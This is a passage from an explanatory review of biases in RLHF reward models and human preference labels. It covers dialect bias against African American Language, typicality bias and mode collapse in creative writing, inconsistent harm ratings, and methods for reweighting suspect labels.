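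Results for stated confidence were mixed. The researchers measured the correlation between the level of confidence a reward model preferred and whether it had the right answer. Completely removing the confidence direction raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 in Skywork-Qwen-8B but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in Skywork-Llama-8B, where the direction evidently carried useful information. Removing half of the direction left Skywork-Llama-8B's correlation at 0.35. For answer order, the repair removed most of DeBERTa's bias on multiple-choice maths but had no effect on Skywork-Llama-8B's.

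Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3% after the length repair and did not change after the hedging repair. The researchers counted any loss reliably smaller than 5 points as acceptable. That threshold is generous, since the scores of the five best models on the leaderboard spanned about 5 points.

They also tested the length repair in best-of-N selection with 64 candidates. On maths, it nearly eliminated the correlation between length and score among answers to the same question and raised the accuracy of the selected answers from 62.1% to 62.8%. For open-ended requests, they built a new direction from open-ended examples, and the selected answers improved for four of the five reward models in a length-adjusted comparison. Developers may therefore need a separate direction for each domain.

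Neither repair has been tested in a full reinforcement learning run against the corrected reward model, as Leng and colleagues' was. In such a run, suppressing one feature may shift the optimization pressure to another.

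## Dialect and familiar phrasing

Raters may also favour writing that feels familiar. They could therefore give lower ratings to answers in a dialect few of them speak, and to original stories or jokes in any dialect.

### Liking what is familiar

Robert Zajonc argued in *The Attitudinal Effects of Mere Exposure* (1968) that repeated exposure to something is enough to make people like it more. Some of his evidence came from word counts. In one count of printed English, "good" appeared 5,122 times and "bad" 1,001 times, and the favourable word was more common in all 19 such pairs from a standard rating scale. In another study he cites, people judged which of two identically pronounced words sounded more pleasant, and they chose the more common word 1,836 times out of 3,132 (59%).

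Word counts can't show whether familiarity causes liking, since people may talk more about things they already like. So Zajonc also ran experiments in which he controlled the exposure. Simply Psychology's *Mere Exposure Effect* describes how he showed English speakers nonsense words, unfamiliar written symbols and photographs of men's faces up to 25 times each. The more often people had seen an item, the more favourably they tended to judge it.

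Repetition may have this effect because it makes things easier to process. If so, anything else that makes a picture easier to process should also make people like it more. *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Affective Judgments* (Reber, Winkielman and Schwarz, 1998) tested this in three experiments with 109 participants. People liked pictures more when they saw them for longer, in higher contrast or just after a matching image. *Processing Fluency and Aesthetic Pleasure* (2004), by the same psychologists, extended the idea to typical examples of a category, which are also easy to process. Statements that are easy to process also seem more likely to be true, as Wänke and Hansen (2015) note in *Relative Processing Fluency*.

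Familiarity doesn't always increase liking. The British Psychological Society describes an experiment that failed to find this effect for faces, perhaps because participants were reluctant to say they disliked someone on sight. Liking also tends to rise with repetition and then fall, so a rater who reads hundreds of AI answers may tire of their stock phrases.

### Reward models and African American Language

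African American Language (AAL) is a variety of English spoken by Black people in the United States and Canada, with its own grammar and pronunciation. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested how 17 reward models treat AAL compared with standard American English, which they call White Mainstream English (WME).

The study started from RewardBench's pairs of better and worse answers and removed the programming examples, which left 1,843 prompts. A program then rewrote the prompts and answers in African American Language (AAL), using ten rules for grammar, such as leaving out "is", and ten for spellings that reflect pronunciation. Each original and its rewrite should therefore differ only in dialect.

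All 17 reward models picked the better answer less often in African American Language (AAL) than in White Mainstream English (WME). Accuracy fell by 1 to 7 percentage points, with an average of 4, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of the models. In one example, a user asks for a partner's iPhone PIN. A reward model scored the refusal higher in the WME version, but in the AAL version it scored the answer that gave out the PIN higher.

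Mire and colleagues also compared the scores of the two dialect versions directly. The table gives the differences, measured in standard deviations. A difference is positive when the reward model scored the WME version higher.

| Texts compared | Range across the 17 models | Models that favoured WME |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench texts, rewritten by program | 0.44 to 1.03 | 17 |
| Human-written pairs, no prompt | −0.65 to 0.34 | 6 (9 favoured AAL, 2 neither) |
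| Answers to a prompt in AAL | 0.34 to 0.85 | 17 |
| Answers to a prompt in WME | 0.39 to 0.96 | 17 |

When the user wrote in African American Language (AAL), every reward model still scored the answer in White Mainstream English (WME) higher. The average gap was 0.57 standard deviations, compared with 0.62 when the user wrote in WME, so the user's dialect made little difference. A policy trained with one of these reward models would be rewarded for answering AAL speakers in WME.

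This incentive is less clearly a bias. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which AAL speakers found a chatbot that used AAL less trustworthy, and less suited to its role, than one that used standard English. Many users may therefore want to write in AAL and read answers in WME. The loss of accuracy is harder to defend, because refusing to reveal someone's PIN is the better answer in either dialect.

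Another reason for doubt is that more reward models favoured AAL than WME on the human-written pairs, which are 2,365 real AAL texts, mostly from Twitter, with WME versions written by people. These texts are unlike chatbot answers, and scoring them with an empty prompt may affect the scores in unknown ways. But the rewritten texts are less natural. AAL-speaking linguistics students who judged the respelling rules on social media posts rated them 4.69 out of 5 for preserving meaning but only 3.01 for naturalness. Some of the penalty may therefore be for odd spelling. Researchers could test this by making the same number of respellings that belong to no dialect and measuring how far the scores fall.

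### Agreement with different groups of people

In *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2025) compared groups of people instead of dialects. They used PRISM, a dataset in which more than 1,500 participants from around the world rated AI answers in their own conversations and reported their age, religion, ethnicity and other characteristics. For each of nine reward models, the researchers calculated how often it ranked two answers in the same order as the participant. Then, for each of nine characteristics, they subtracted the lowest group's rate from the highest group's.

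| Characteristic | Gap between highest and lowest group (points) | Reward models with a significant difference |
|---|---|---|
| Ethnicity | 3.5 to 8.4 | 9 of 9 |
| Location | 2.7 to 8.1 | 8 of 9 |
| Religion | 7.8 to 16.1 | 8 of 9 |
| Gender | 0.8 to 5.6 | 4 of 9 |

A characteristic with many small groups will produce extreme agreement rates by chance, so a large gap can mislead. One reward model had a 10-point gap in agreement between religions that was not statistically significant. Participants also wrote their own prompts, so a reward model could agree less with one group because that group's members asked harder questions or chose between more closely matched answers.

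In a second test, Li and colleagues prompted language models such as GPT-4o to answer controversial questions as a member of each group, then compared the average scores. Answers written from a non-binary person's perspective scored −6.02, compared with −5.57 for a man's and −5.47 for a woman's. Answers from non-religious perspectives scored higher than those from any religion's. However, these answers are language models' portrayals of each group, and they may differ in quality as well as viewpoint.

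*Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All* (2025) also reports that, for at least 23 of the 28 possible pairs of groups, each reward model tested gave the two groups significantly different average scores. Comparing these averages is meaningful only if the groups' texts answer the same prompts, because preference training compares answers to the same prompt and does not determine how scores for different prompts should relate.

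Li and colleagues tried to reduce the gaps by training two reward models to give similar scores to the different groups' answers, with a penalty for moving far from the original model. The average gap in agreement fell from 5.9 to 3.4 points for one model and from 5.5 to 3.1 for the other, but accuracy fell by 3 to 11 points across the four categories of a standard test. The researchers acknowledge the danger that a reward model could satisfy the fairness goal perfectly by giving every answer the same score. *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (2026) instead builds a fairness constraint into the original training, requiring the reward model to rank answers correctly about as often for every group. That goal more closely matches the problem of lower accuracy in AAL.

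### Whether raters caused the gaps

Neither Mire and colleagues nor Li and colleagues traced the gaps to raters. Mire and colleagues ran a dialect classifier on public preference datasets but did not ask people to compare the two dialects. They found little AAL in the datasets and suggest that this shortage partly explains the lower accuracy. If so, the raters may have judged every answer fairly, and the reward model had too few AAL examples to learn from. The model could also have inherited the preference from its base model.

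Mire and colleagues cite research in which raters were more likely to label tweets as offensive if they were written in AAL. Raters who react this way might also reject a helpful answer written in AAL, though comparing two answers is a related but different task.

The participants in PRISM expressed real preferences, but their labels did not train the nine reward models. Li and colleagues suggest that the gaps reflect who does the labelling, since much of this work goes to regions where people speak good English and wages are low. They explain the high scores for Asian perspectives the same way, but attribute the high scores for North American and European perspectives to greater chatbot use there. Without records of who labelled the data, explanations like these could fit almost any pattern.

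Researchers could test this directly by giving raters the same pairs of answers in both dialects and recording whether the raters speak AAL. If raters who don't speak it chose the better answer less often in AAL than in the other dialect, their labels would contain errors that depend on dialect. Researchers could then train a separate reward model on each group's labels, starting from the same base model.

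### Typical wording in preference data

To study familiar phrasing, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) examined the human preference labels themselves. They measured how typical a text is by the probability a base model assigns to it. A base model learns to predict ordinary human writing, so it gives conventional text a high probability. *Verbalized Sampling* calls raters' preference for such text "typicality bias."

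Their main test used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated each answer separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. The researchers took 6,874 pairs of answers that responded to the same prompt and had the same correctness rating. For each answer, they calculated the average log-probability per token (a word or part of a word) under two large base models. They fitted a Bradley–Terry model to see whether the more typical (higher-probability) answer tended to have the higher helpfulness rating.

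Raters favored more typical answers. The weight on typicality, $\alpha$, was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with the other, each with a standard error of 0.07. When one answer was a standard deviation more typical than the other, the odds that raters found it more helpful were 1.42 to 1.47 times as high. If the two answers were otherwise equal, raters would choose the more typical one about 59% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.35 to 0.39. The weight was slightly smaller, at 0.46 to 0.49, in a regression on all 28,283 pairs that controlled for correctness.

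Equally correct texts can still differ in quality. A garbled sentence is improbable, and raters have good reason to find it less helpful. Length may also contribute. The first few words of a text are the hardest to predict, so longer texts tend to have a higher average probability per token, and raters may have liked the extra detail. The estimate is therefore good evidence that raters choose typical text more often, but some of the preference may be for clarity or length.

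Zhang and colleagues also sampled 2,500 pairs from each of four other datasets. The answer that was more probable under the base model was preferred 4 to 12 percentage points more often than chance, depending on the dataset and the model. This test did not control for correctness, and two of the datasets, UltraFeedback and Skywork, contain mostly machine-made labels, so it adds little to the evidence about human preferences.

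### From a preference for typical text to a narrower policy

To work out what this does to a policy, Zhang and colleagues split the reward for an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ into its true quality and a bonus for typicality:

$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \ln \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the base model gives the answer. As in the earlier calculations, the ideal policy multiplies that probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $\beta$ is the penalty weight. The typicality bonus contributes a factor of

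$$e^{(\alpha/\beta)\ln \pi_{\text{ref}}} = \pi_{\text{ref}}^{\,\alpha/\beta},$$

so the policy's probability for each answer is proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\gamma}\; e^{r_{\text{true}}(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}.$$

If raters have no typicality bias, $\gamma$ is 1. With any positive bias, $\gamma$ is larger than 1, which makes probable answers more probable and rare ones rarer. A stronger bias or a weaker penalty increases the effect. Researchers use the term mode collapse for a policy that ends up giving only a few of the answers it could have given.

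Suppose a base model can give three equally good jokes, with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. Let $\alpha$ be 0.5 and $\beta$ be 0.25, so $\gamma$ is 3. The cubes of the probabilities are 0.125, 0.027 and 0.008, which add up to 0.16. Dividing each cube by this total gives the middle column of the table.

| Joke | Base model | Policy, $\gamma = 3$ | Policy, $\gamma = 1.02$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 78% | 50.3% |
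| B | 30% | 17% | 29.9% |
| C | 20% | 5% | 19.8% |

The chance that two users get the same joke rises from 38% to 64%, although no joke is better than another.

The last column shows a gap in the argument. Zhang and colleagues estimated $\alpha$ from the average log-probability per token, but the derivation uses the log-probability of the whole answer, which is the sum over its tokens. If each joke were 100 tokens long and the reward depended on the average, the bonus would be a hundredth as large. The exponent would then be 1.02, and the policy would tell the three jokes almost as often as the base model did.

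A reward for typical wording can still change a policy's style. In the HelpSteer pairs, a difference of one standard deviation makes each token about 1.8 times as probable on average. Suppose a policy writes half its stories in a conventional style and half in an unusual one, the styles differ by this amount, and the stories are equally good. A reward gap of 0.35 with the same $\beta$ would raise the conventional share to 80%. The measured bias could therefore make stories more conventional, but it doesn't explain why a policy would tell the same story repeatedly.

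### Why creative writing is most exposed

The effect of typicality depends on how much answers differ in true quality. If joke C in the example were better than the others by 1.0, its probability relative to theirs would increase by a factor of $e^{1/0.25}$, or about 55. The policy would then produce it 74% of the time, even with $\gamma = 3$. In mathematics, a right answer has this kind of advantage over a wrong one, and a policy that always gives the right answer loses nothing important.

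A request for a joke or a short story has many good answers, so a small bonus for typical wording can determine which one is chosen. When Zhang and colleagues asked a model five times for a joke about cars, it gave the same pun about a fork in the road every time. A user who asks only once may be happy with that pun.

A preference for convention is also more clearly a bias when raters judge fiction. Someone who asks how to reset a router probably wants ordinary wording, but instructions for judging fiction may ask for originality. Raters who follow such instructions should not mark a story down for being unexpected.

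### Other explanations for reduced variety

Zhang and colleagues measured how much poems by the 70-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3 differed in meaning at successive stages of training, on a scale from 0 to 100%. The score fell from 45.4% for the base model to 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8% after direct preference optimization. Each stage roughly halved the variety, so much of the loss came before the model learned from any preference comparisons.

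Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, found an even larger role for supervised fine-tuning. They had two 7-billion-parameter model families, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, write short stories at every stage of training, and measured how surprising each token was to another family's base model. After supervised fine-tuning, the stories were 9.2% less surprising for OLMo-2 and 24.9% less surprising for Zephyr. After preference training, the reductions were slightly smaller, at 7.0% and 24.0%. If preference training had rewarded generally typical text, the reductions should have grown. The stories did become more familiar to each family's own trained model, which suggests that they moved towards a style specific to that family.

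These results are weak evidence about human raters, because language models supplied most of the preference labels for Tülu 3, OLMo-2 and Zephyr. A fairer test of typicality bias would examine a model trained on human comparisons.

Other research attributes more of the loss of variety to preference training. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) summarizes work by Liu in which supervised fine-tuning preserved variety and direct preference optimization reduced it. After direct preference optimization, models gave answers that all had essentially the same meaning on 40% to 79% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a test of factual accuracy. Agreement on a factual question can be good, so this is weaker evidence about fiction. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) may help reconcile the findings. It reports that supervised fine-tuning can raise or lower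 variety towards that of the training examples, and that some models start out too varied.

Preference training can reduce variety even when raters don't favour familiar text. Suppose 60% of raters prefer rhymed poems and 40% prefer free verse. By the calculation used earlier for agreement with false beliefs, a policy that started with equal numbers of each would write rhymed poems 88% of the time at an optimisation strength of 5. This happens even if every rater reports her taste honestly, because a single score favours the majority. Zhang and colleagues list this effect as an existing explanation for mode collapse, along with the rigid format of chat prompts, and present typicality bias as an additional cause.

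Some repetition may have a more specific source. *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (2026) traces language models' habit of writing about a lighthouse keeper called Elias to training documents. A general preference for familiar prose would not explain why a model settles on that name. The theory of typicality bias does predict, however, that a trained policy's most likely answers were already the base model's most likely answers. Researchers could test this by counting how often the base model writes about Elias.

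### Asking for several answers at once

Zhang and colleagues' remedy, verbalized sampling, does not change the trained model. The user asks, for example, for five jokes with a probability for each, instead of one joke. In creative writing, this produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much variety as asking for one answer. After preference training, Tülu 3 kept about 67% of the base model's variety with verbalized sampling, compared with 24% with ordinary requests.

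Much of the benefit seems to come from asking for several answers. When people rated how much pairs of jokes differed on a four-point scale, jokes from single requests scored 1.83, those from a plain request for five scored 2.93, and those from verbalized sampling scored 3.01. Verbalized sampling had a clearer advantage for poems, scoring 2.39 against 2.07 for a plain list. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that on simple questions with many valid answers, verbalized sampling did about as well as, or worse than, asking for all the answers. With up to 100 answers, GPT-4o covered 93% of the valid ones when asked for a full list and 87% with a version of verbalized sampling.

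The remedy of asking for a list shows that a trained model can still produce many answers it rarely gives. Because this should help whether the raters, the example answers or the chat format made those answers rare, it doesn't identify the cause.

### One possible cause, two kinds of harm

A reward for probable text could produce both problems. If AAL is rarer than WME in a base model's training data, the same answer will usually be less probable in AAL and will lose part of its typicality bonus, even if no rater dislikes the dialect. Researchers could test this by comparing AAL and WME answers to which a base model assigns equal probability. If their reward scores still differed, that would suggest that something about the dialect itself matters. Rarity cannot be the only factor, because several reward models scored the AAL versions of the human-written texts higher.

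Dialect bias harms identifiable people. An AAL speaker may get a worse answer than someone who asks the same question in WME, and one matched pair can reveal the difference. AAL speakers can also tell developers which dialect they want in reply. When the problem is reduced variety, each user may still get a good story and have no reason to complain. The loss appears only when someone compares many answers to the same prompt, and a rater choosing between two stories never does that.

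Developers could in principle address both problems by subtracting a typicality bonus from the reward, but nonsense is improbable too, just like dialect and original writing. Nik Khah and Bahreini note that text sampled to be improbable is often defective. For dialect, developers could instead require equal accuracy on matched prompts in AAL and WME. For variety, they would have to reward a set of answers together, because scoring one story alone can't show whether the policy gives everyone else the same story.

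## Harm ratings from inconsistent raters

The earlier sections rest on the assumption that a rater's choice expresses some judgement, even if a distorted one. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, that some raters have no view and answer because the task requires it, so their labels record no preference. They want developers to check for this before deciding how to combine different raters' answers.

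### Why a label may not record a preference

In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse compared people's answers to the same political questions at different times. On several issues the answers correlated so weakly that many people seemed to be answering at random. Survey researchers call an answer with no opinion behind it a non-attitude. Answers also shift a good deal when a survey adds an "I don't know" option. To detect non-attitudes, developers can show raters some items twice, far enough apart that they don't remember their first answer. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of 10,000 items at 50 cents each would add $250 to a $5,000 budget.

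People may also form a preference only when someone asks for it, as the psychologist Paul Slovic argued in 1995. In experiments he published with Sarah Lichtenstein in 1971, people chose one gamble over another and then put a higher price on the gamble they had rejected. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found that people choose differently when they read about a 90% survival rate than a 10% mortality rate. Such a preference is real at the time, but it depends on what the question brings to mind. Developers can detect it by asking the same question in different words.

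Finally, raters may have stable preferences but understand the question differently. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and another easy to act on. When the user asks whether she may take back the car, the first might choose the frank answer and the second the reassuring one, only because they disagree about what "helpful" means. Survey researchers have often found that the same question measures different things in different cultural groups. Repeating or rewording items won't reveal this, because each rater is consistent. Researchers have to interview raters, or look for items on which two groups differ even though they agree on related items.

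### Repeated exchanges in PRISM

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistent ratings in PRISM, the conversation dataset from the section on dialect, where participants scored answers on a 100-point scale. They found 683 pairs of nearly identical prompts for which the same person had scored both answers. The two scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 pairs (20%), but only 65 of those 136 pairs had identical answers. People can reasonably give different scores to different answers, so the 20% figure is weak evidence of inconsistency.

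The researchers then narrowed these pairs to 44 in which the prompt, the answer and the model were the same. The scores in these pairs differed by 35 points on average. The table shows how the researchers explained the differences.

| Explanation | Cases | Example | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | "Hello", answered with a greeting and an offer of help | 10, 50, 100 |
| Preference constructed on the spot | 14 | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 |
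| Carelessness or confusion | 4 | An answer that only repeated the prompt | 47, 1 |
| Real but unsettled view | 1 | Agreement with a user's statement about insurrection | 63, 85 |

Of the 44 cases, 18 involved greetings, thanks and similar small talk, and only four involved ethics or politics. These counts can't show which content people rate least consistently, so they don't contradict the paper's claim that the problem is common in value judgements. Small talk would dominate any list of repeated exchanges, because a chat system is much more likely to give the same answer twice to "Hello" than to a political question. The paper also doesn't report how many repeated exchanges received consistent scores.

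The explanations are also partly circular. The researchers classified all 18 cases of small talk as non-attitudes because they could think of no reason to prefer one score to another. A participant might have had a reason, such as having just seen a friendlier greeting from another model.

Random scores for greetings would probably do little harm to a reward model, because random error shrinks reward gaps without reversing them. Comparisons may also be more stable than scores. Someone who gives an answer 87 points one day and 54 the next might prefer it to the same alternative on both days.

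### Two wordings of the same request

In PluriHarms, the other dataset, 100 people rated how harmful various requests to an AI system are, from 0 to 100. The researchers found seven pairs of similar requests. In 240 of 673 cases (36%), the same person's ratings of the two requests in a pair differed by at least 15 points. However, the researchers themselves thought that one request was more harmful than the other in four of the pairs. By the definitions in the paper's appendix, about 106 of the 240 differences were in the direction they considered correct.

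The other three pairs are a better test, because the researchers judged that both versions asked for the same thing.

| Request | Mean rating, first wording | Mean rating, second wording | Raters who differed by more than 30 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where Goldman Sachs executives studied | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5.0% |
| How to find weaknesses in an app | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22.2% |
| How to override a reactor's safety systems | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24.2% |

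Large differences were much more common for the two technical requests, which most people lack the knowledge to judge. For the app, the individual differences almost cancelled out. For the reactor, the second wording lowered the average rating by 15 points, and one person's rating fell from 100 to 0. A reward model trained on ratings like these could learn to treat one wording of a request as less dangerous than another.

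One researcher alone judged the two reactor requests to be equivalent, which is debatable. The first mentions ignoring alarms, while the second mentions maximizing power output, which may sound more like ordinary engineering. There are only three such pairs, so the result depends heavily on this one.

Some ratings look careless. In the four pairs where one request seemed worse, 7.9% of ratings scored the milder request as more harmful by more than 15 points. One person gave 100 to a request for a story about children tormenting a cat and 6 to a request for a more graphic version.

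Ghafouri and colleagues also surveyed 15 new participants, who rated two pairs of reworded harm requests and some PRISM-style answers. They report that about 13% of participants (two people) gave at least one pair of equivalent items scores that differed by 15 points or more. With so few participants, the true share could be from about 2% to 40%. The 13% is also hard to reconcile with the paper's other results. The average rating for one pair changed by at least 26 points, which could hardly happen if only two of the 15 people had changed their ratings by 15 or more. The survey is therefore very weak evidence of how common wording effects are.

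### The link between inconsistency and leniency

The paper claims that inconsistent raters are more lenient about harm. According to its abstract, filtering out the most inconsistent raters changes the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts and moves the mean rating by over 13 points.

These figures rest on a different measure of inconsistency. Three language models sorted the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm. For each rater and theme, the researchers calculated

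$$\text{inconsistency ratio} = \frac{\text{variance of the rater's scores within the theme}}{\text{expected variance of equally many of the rater's scores drawn at random}}.$$

A ratio near 1 means that a rater's scores vary as much within a theme as across unrelated prompts. Raters with below-average ratios, who were presumed to have more stable views, gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher than the other half did. The correlation between a rater's ratio and mean harm rating was −0.65.

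But the ratio compares scores for different prompts, so it doesn't show whether a rater would give the same prompt the same score twice. Suppose a theme contains five privacy requests, from looking up a company's address to stalking someone. One rater scores all five at 90, and another scores them 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. The first rater's ratio is zero and the second's is much higher, although the second may be the more careful judge. The second rater's average is also lower (50 against 90), so some of the link between inconsistency and leniency could come from raters who distinguish mild requests from serious ones.

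The 13-point figure is the gap between the more consistent half of the raters and the less consistent half. If the halves are equal in size, the overall average lies midway between their averages, so removing the less consistent half raises it by only 6.6 points.

The 18.6% is also unclear. The researchers repeatedly drew five raters for each of the 150 prompts in PluriHarms and recorded whether most of the five scored the prompt above 50. Compared with draws from all raters, the verdict changed for 17 prompts (about 11%) when they drew only from the more consistent half, and for 11 when they drew only from the less consistent half. Together, these make 28 prompts, or 18.7%, which may explain the published figure, but neither filter alone changed all 28.

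Chance may also explain some changes. If 55% of raters consider a request harmful, two separate panels of five will reach opposite verdicts 48% of the time. Repeated draws reduce this problem, but the paper doesn't report how many verdicts would change between two sets of draws from the same raters.

### Poor raters or hard questions

The researchers' statistical model suggests that inconsistency depends more on the theme than on the rater. After they accounted for age, politics, religion and other characteristics, the theme explained about half of the remaining variation in the ratio, while differences between raters explained about 11%. Some themes may raise harder questions or contain a wider range of requests. Because the problem lies mostly in the prompts, removing raters would be a poor remedy.

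Filtering could also remove a real minority view. None of the characteristics in the model strongly predicted a rater's ratio, so a filter would not obviously exclude one demographic group, but it would remove many of the people who think fewer requests are harmful. If these people would give the same ratings again, the filter makes the reward model stricter by removing one side of a disagreement. Researchers could test this by asking them to rate the same prompts a few weeks later.

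Ghafouri and colleagues note that inconsistencies persist among raters who pass attention checks, in reply to the related objection that the raters were merely inattentive. They acknowledge that nobody has yet shown whether filtering or reweighting by consistency improves a reward model. Their study also doesn't train a reward model, so it doesn't test whether the inconsistencies transfer from the labels to the model.

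### Working conditions and beliefs about the model

A rater's judgement may also change with working conditions. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that raters under prolonged emotional strain come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and delay practical advice. The strain could come from distressing prompts in the comparisons or from other work, such as moderating violent or abusive content. Most of the evidence of strain is about content moderators, and there is little about people who compare AI answers.

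The theory predicts that a rater's preference for comforting answers grows with exposure to distressing material. Only companies with records of each rater's work could test this. Outsiders could instead test the theory's prediction that the trained system will be unusually comforting when users describe grief or loneliness, but not when they ask factual questions. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose an audit with 200 prompts, 50 each on trauma, loneliness, neutral information and borderline safety requests. They plan to try it on three successive versions of Tülu 3.

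The paper reports no results from this audit and no measured effect of strain on labels. The pilot couldn't find such an effect either, because GPT-4o rather than people supplied the preference ratings for Tülu 3. The pilot is meant to check that the measures of comforting language work. Finding an effect of strain would require an experiment in which raters judged the same neutral pairs after seeing either distressing or ordinary material.

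Raters may also choose badly because they misjudge what a model can do. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer one. The short road is better for a perfect driver, but if raters reward taking it and the trained car still makes mistakes, the car may drive off the cliff.

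They tested whether such beliefs affect choices by showing people a video of a simulated car driving either well or badly. A control group saw no video. Participants then compared 15 pairs of clips, each pair showing a faster drive and a more cautious one. Those who saw the bad driving preferred caution more than those who saw the good driving (p = 0.015), but the effect was small and neither group differed significantly from the control group. Each group had 46 people, and the analysis used only answers participants gave with extremely high confidence.

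In a simulation with artificial raters, accurate beliefs about the system usually led to the best results. When a system made no random moves, raters who knew this trained it to an average score of 7.9, compared with 3.5 for raters who thought half its moves were random. The one exception was when 10% of the moves were random, where raters who assumed none were did better than those who knew the true rate. Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing raters typical examples of the system's current behaviour. Nobody has tested whether this would change how people judge written answers, but it could matter when the answer is a plan that an AI agent will carry out.

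### Changing the question or training the raters

If raters interpret a question differently from how the training algorithm assumes they do, developers can change the algorithm or try to change how raters answer. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tried the second approach in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, using a simple driving game. A vehicle loses a point for each move, gains one for each coin and gains 50 for reaching its destination. People watched two short stretches of driving and chose between them.

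People could judge a stretch by the points it earned or by how good its decisions were. A vehicle that stops to collect coins may have more points than one that has made better progress towards the 50-point goal. The researchers tried several ways to move people towards each standard.

| Change | People per group | Towards points earned | Towards good decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the relevant figure for each stretch | 39 to 43 | Clear shift | Clear shift |
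| Teaching people the standard | 10 | Clear shift | Clear shift |
| Teaching it in one game and testing it in another | 10 | Clear shift | No shift |
| Changing only the question | 9 | Small shift | No significant shift |

Showing the figures works only when the developer already knows the right reward, so it is no use in practice. Teaching had the strongest practical effect, but people who learned to calculate the quality of decisions did not use this method in the new game. They also reported more difficulty concentrating, so it may have been too tiring.

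The question was easiest to change. The researchers replaced "Which path do you prefer?" with "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" for one group and "Which path reflects better decision-making?" for another. Only the first change had a statistically significant effect. In a version of the game with random events, they asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to make people consider where the vehicle ended up, but this significantly shifted people's choices towards judging the decisions instead. Raters may not understand a new question as intended, so developers need to test it.

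Labels that better fit the algorithm's assumptions usually, but not always, produced a better reward function. People who learned to judge by points did so more consistently, but the reward function learned from their choices performed worse than the control group's. Consistent labels can still lack information the algorithm needs.

These experiments are very different from harm rating, because the researchers taught everyone the scoring rules and knew the correct answer under each standard. For harm, developers would first have to decide what raters should judge, such as the likely damage or the user's apparent intent. They could then test whether asking raters a more specific question brings the ratings for the two reactor requests closer together.

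### Giving suspect labels less weight

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, keep the labels but change how much the reward model learns from each one. They add a rationality parameter, $b$, to the Bradley–Terry formula. It measures how reliably a rater's choices follow the rater's underlying values:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-b(r_A-r_B)}}$$

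Setting $b$ to 1 gives the usual formula. At zero, choices are coin flips and reveal nothing about the scores. Developers normally use one value for every label, but Horter and colleagues have a language model estimate the probability, $D$, that a cognitive bias influenced the choice. They then set

$$b = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-k(t-D)}},$$

where $t$ is the level of suspicion at which $b$ falls to one half, and $k$ controls how sharply it falls. In their main experiment, $t$ was 0.40 and $k$ was 30. A label with a 20% chance of bias therefore gets a $b$ of 0.998, while one with a 60% chance gets 0.0025.

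Suppose that three raters choose a biased answer and one chooses the correct answer. With $b = 1$ for all four labels, the biased answer leads by ln 3, or 1.10. Using 0.5 for all four would only double this lead to 2.20, because the formula now assumes that raters need a larger difference in score to produce the same three-to-one split. Now suppose the judge gives the three biased choices a $D$ of 0.6 and the correct choice a $D$ of 0.2. If $g$ is the correct answer's lead, training minimizes

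$$\ln(1+e^{-0.998g}) + 3\ln(1+e^{0.0025g}).$$

The minimum is at about $g = 5.6$, so the correct answer wins despite having only one vote. If the judge had these probabilities reversed, the biased answer would lead by 7.8 instead of 1.10.

Horter and colleagues tested the method on questions designed to produce 29 cognitive biases, such as anchoring, in which people rely too much on the first piece of information they receive. They simulated raters who chose the biased answer three times as often as the correct one. A 7-billion-parameter Mistral model answered 42.4% of test questions correctly before training. Ordinary training on these labels reduced its accuracy to 1.8%, while training with the adjusted parameter raised it to 67.6%. When biased and correct labels were equally common, accuracy was 47.9% after ordinary training and 82.7% with the adjusted parameter.

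This is good evidence that a bias can pass from labels through a reward model to a policy, and that reweighting can stop it. However, the labels were simulated, every question had a correct answer, and the bias was far stronger than in most real preference data.

The method also depends on how well the judge recognizes each bias. Compared with ordinary training, accuracy improved by over 80 percentage points for the 21 biases that the judge recognized more than 85% of the time, but by at most 1 point for the four that it recognized less than 55% of the time. The researchers had also used 20 labelled examples of each bias to find the biases on which the judge was usually wrong, and reversed its verdicts for those biases. A developer who didn't know which biases to expect could not do this.

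In a smaller test, adjusting $b$ according to whether the question was likely to cause bias did not help. The adjustment helped only when the judge assessed the answer the rater had chosen. In effect, this discounted choices the judge rated as mistaken, so much of the improvement may have come from the judge's own knowledge of the right answers. Comparing the results with those of a reward model trained on the judge's choices alone would show whether the human labels add anything.

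This matters more for harm ratings, which have no answer key. If the judge treated lenient ratings as a sign of bias, it would discount many of the same people that the consistency filter does, and the developer could not check whether those people were wrong.

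## Biases that come from the base model

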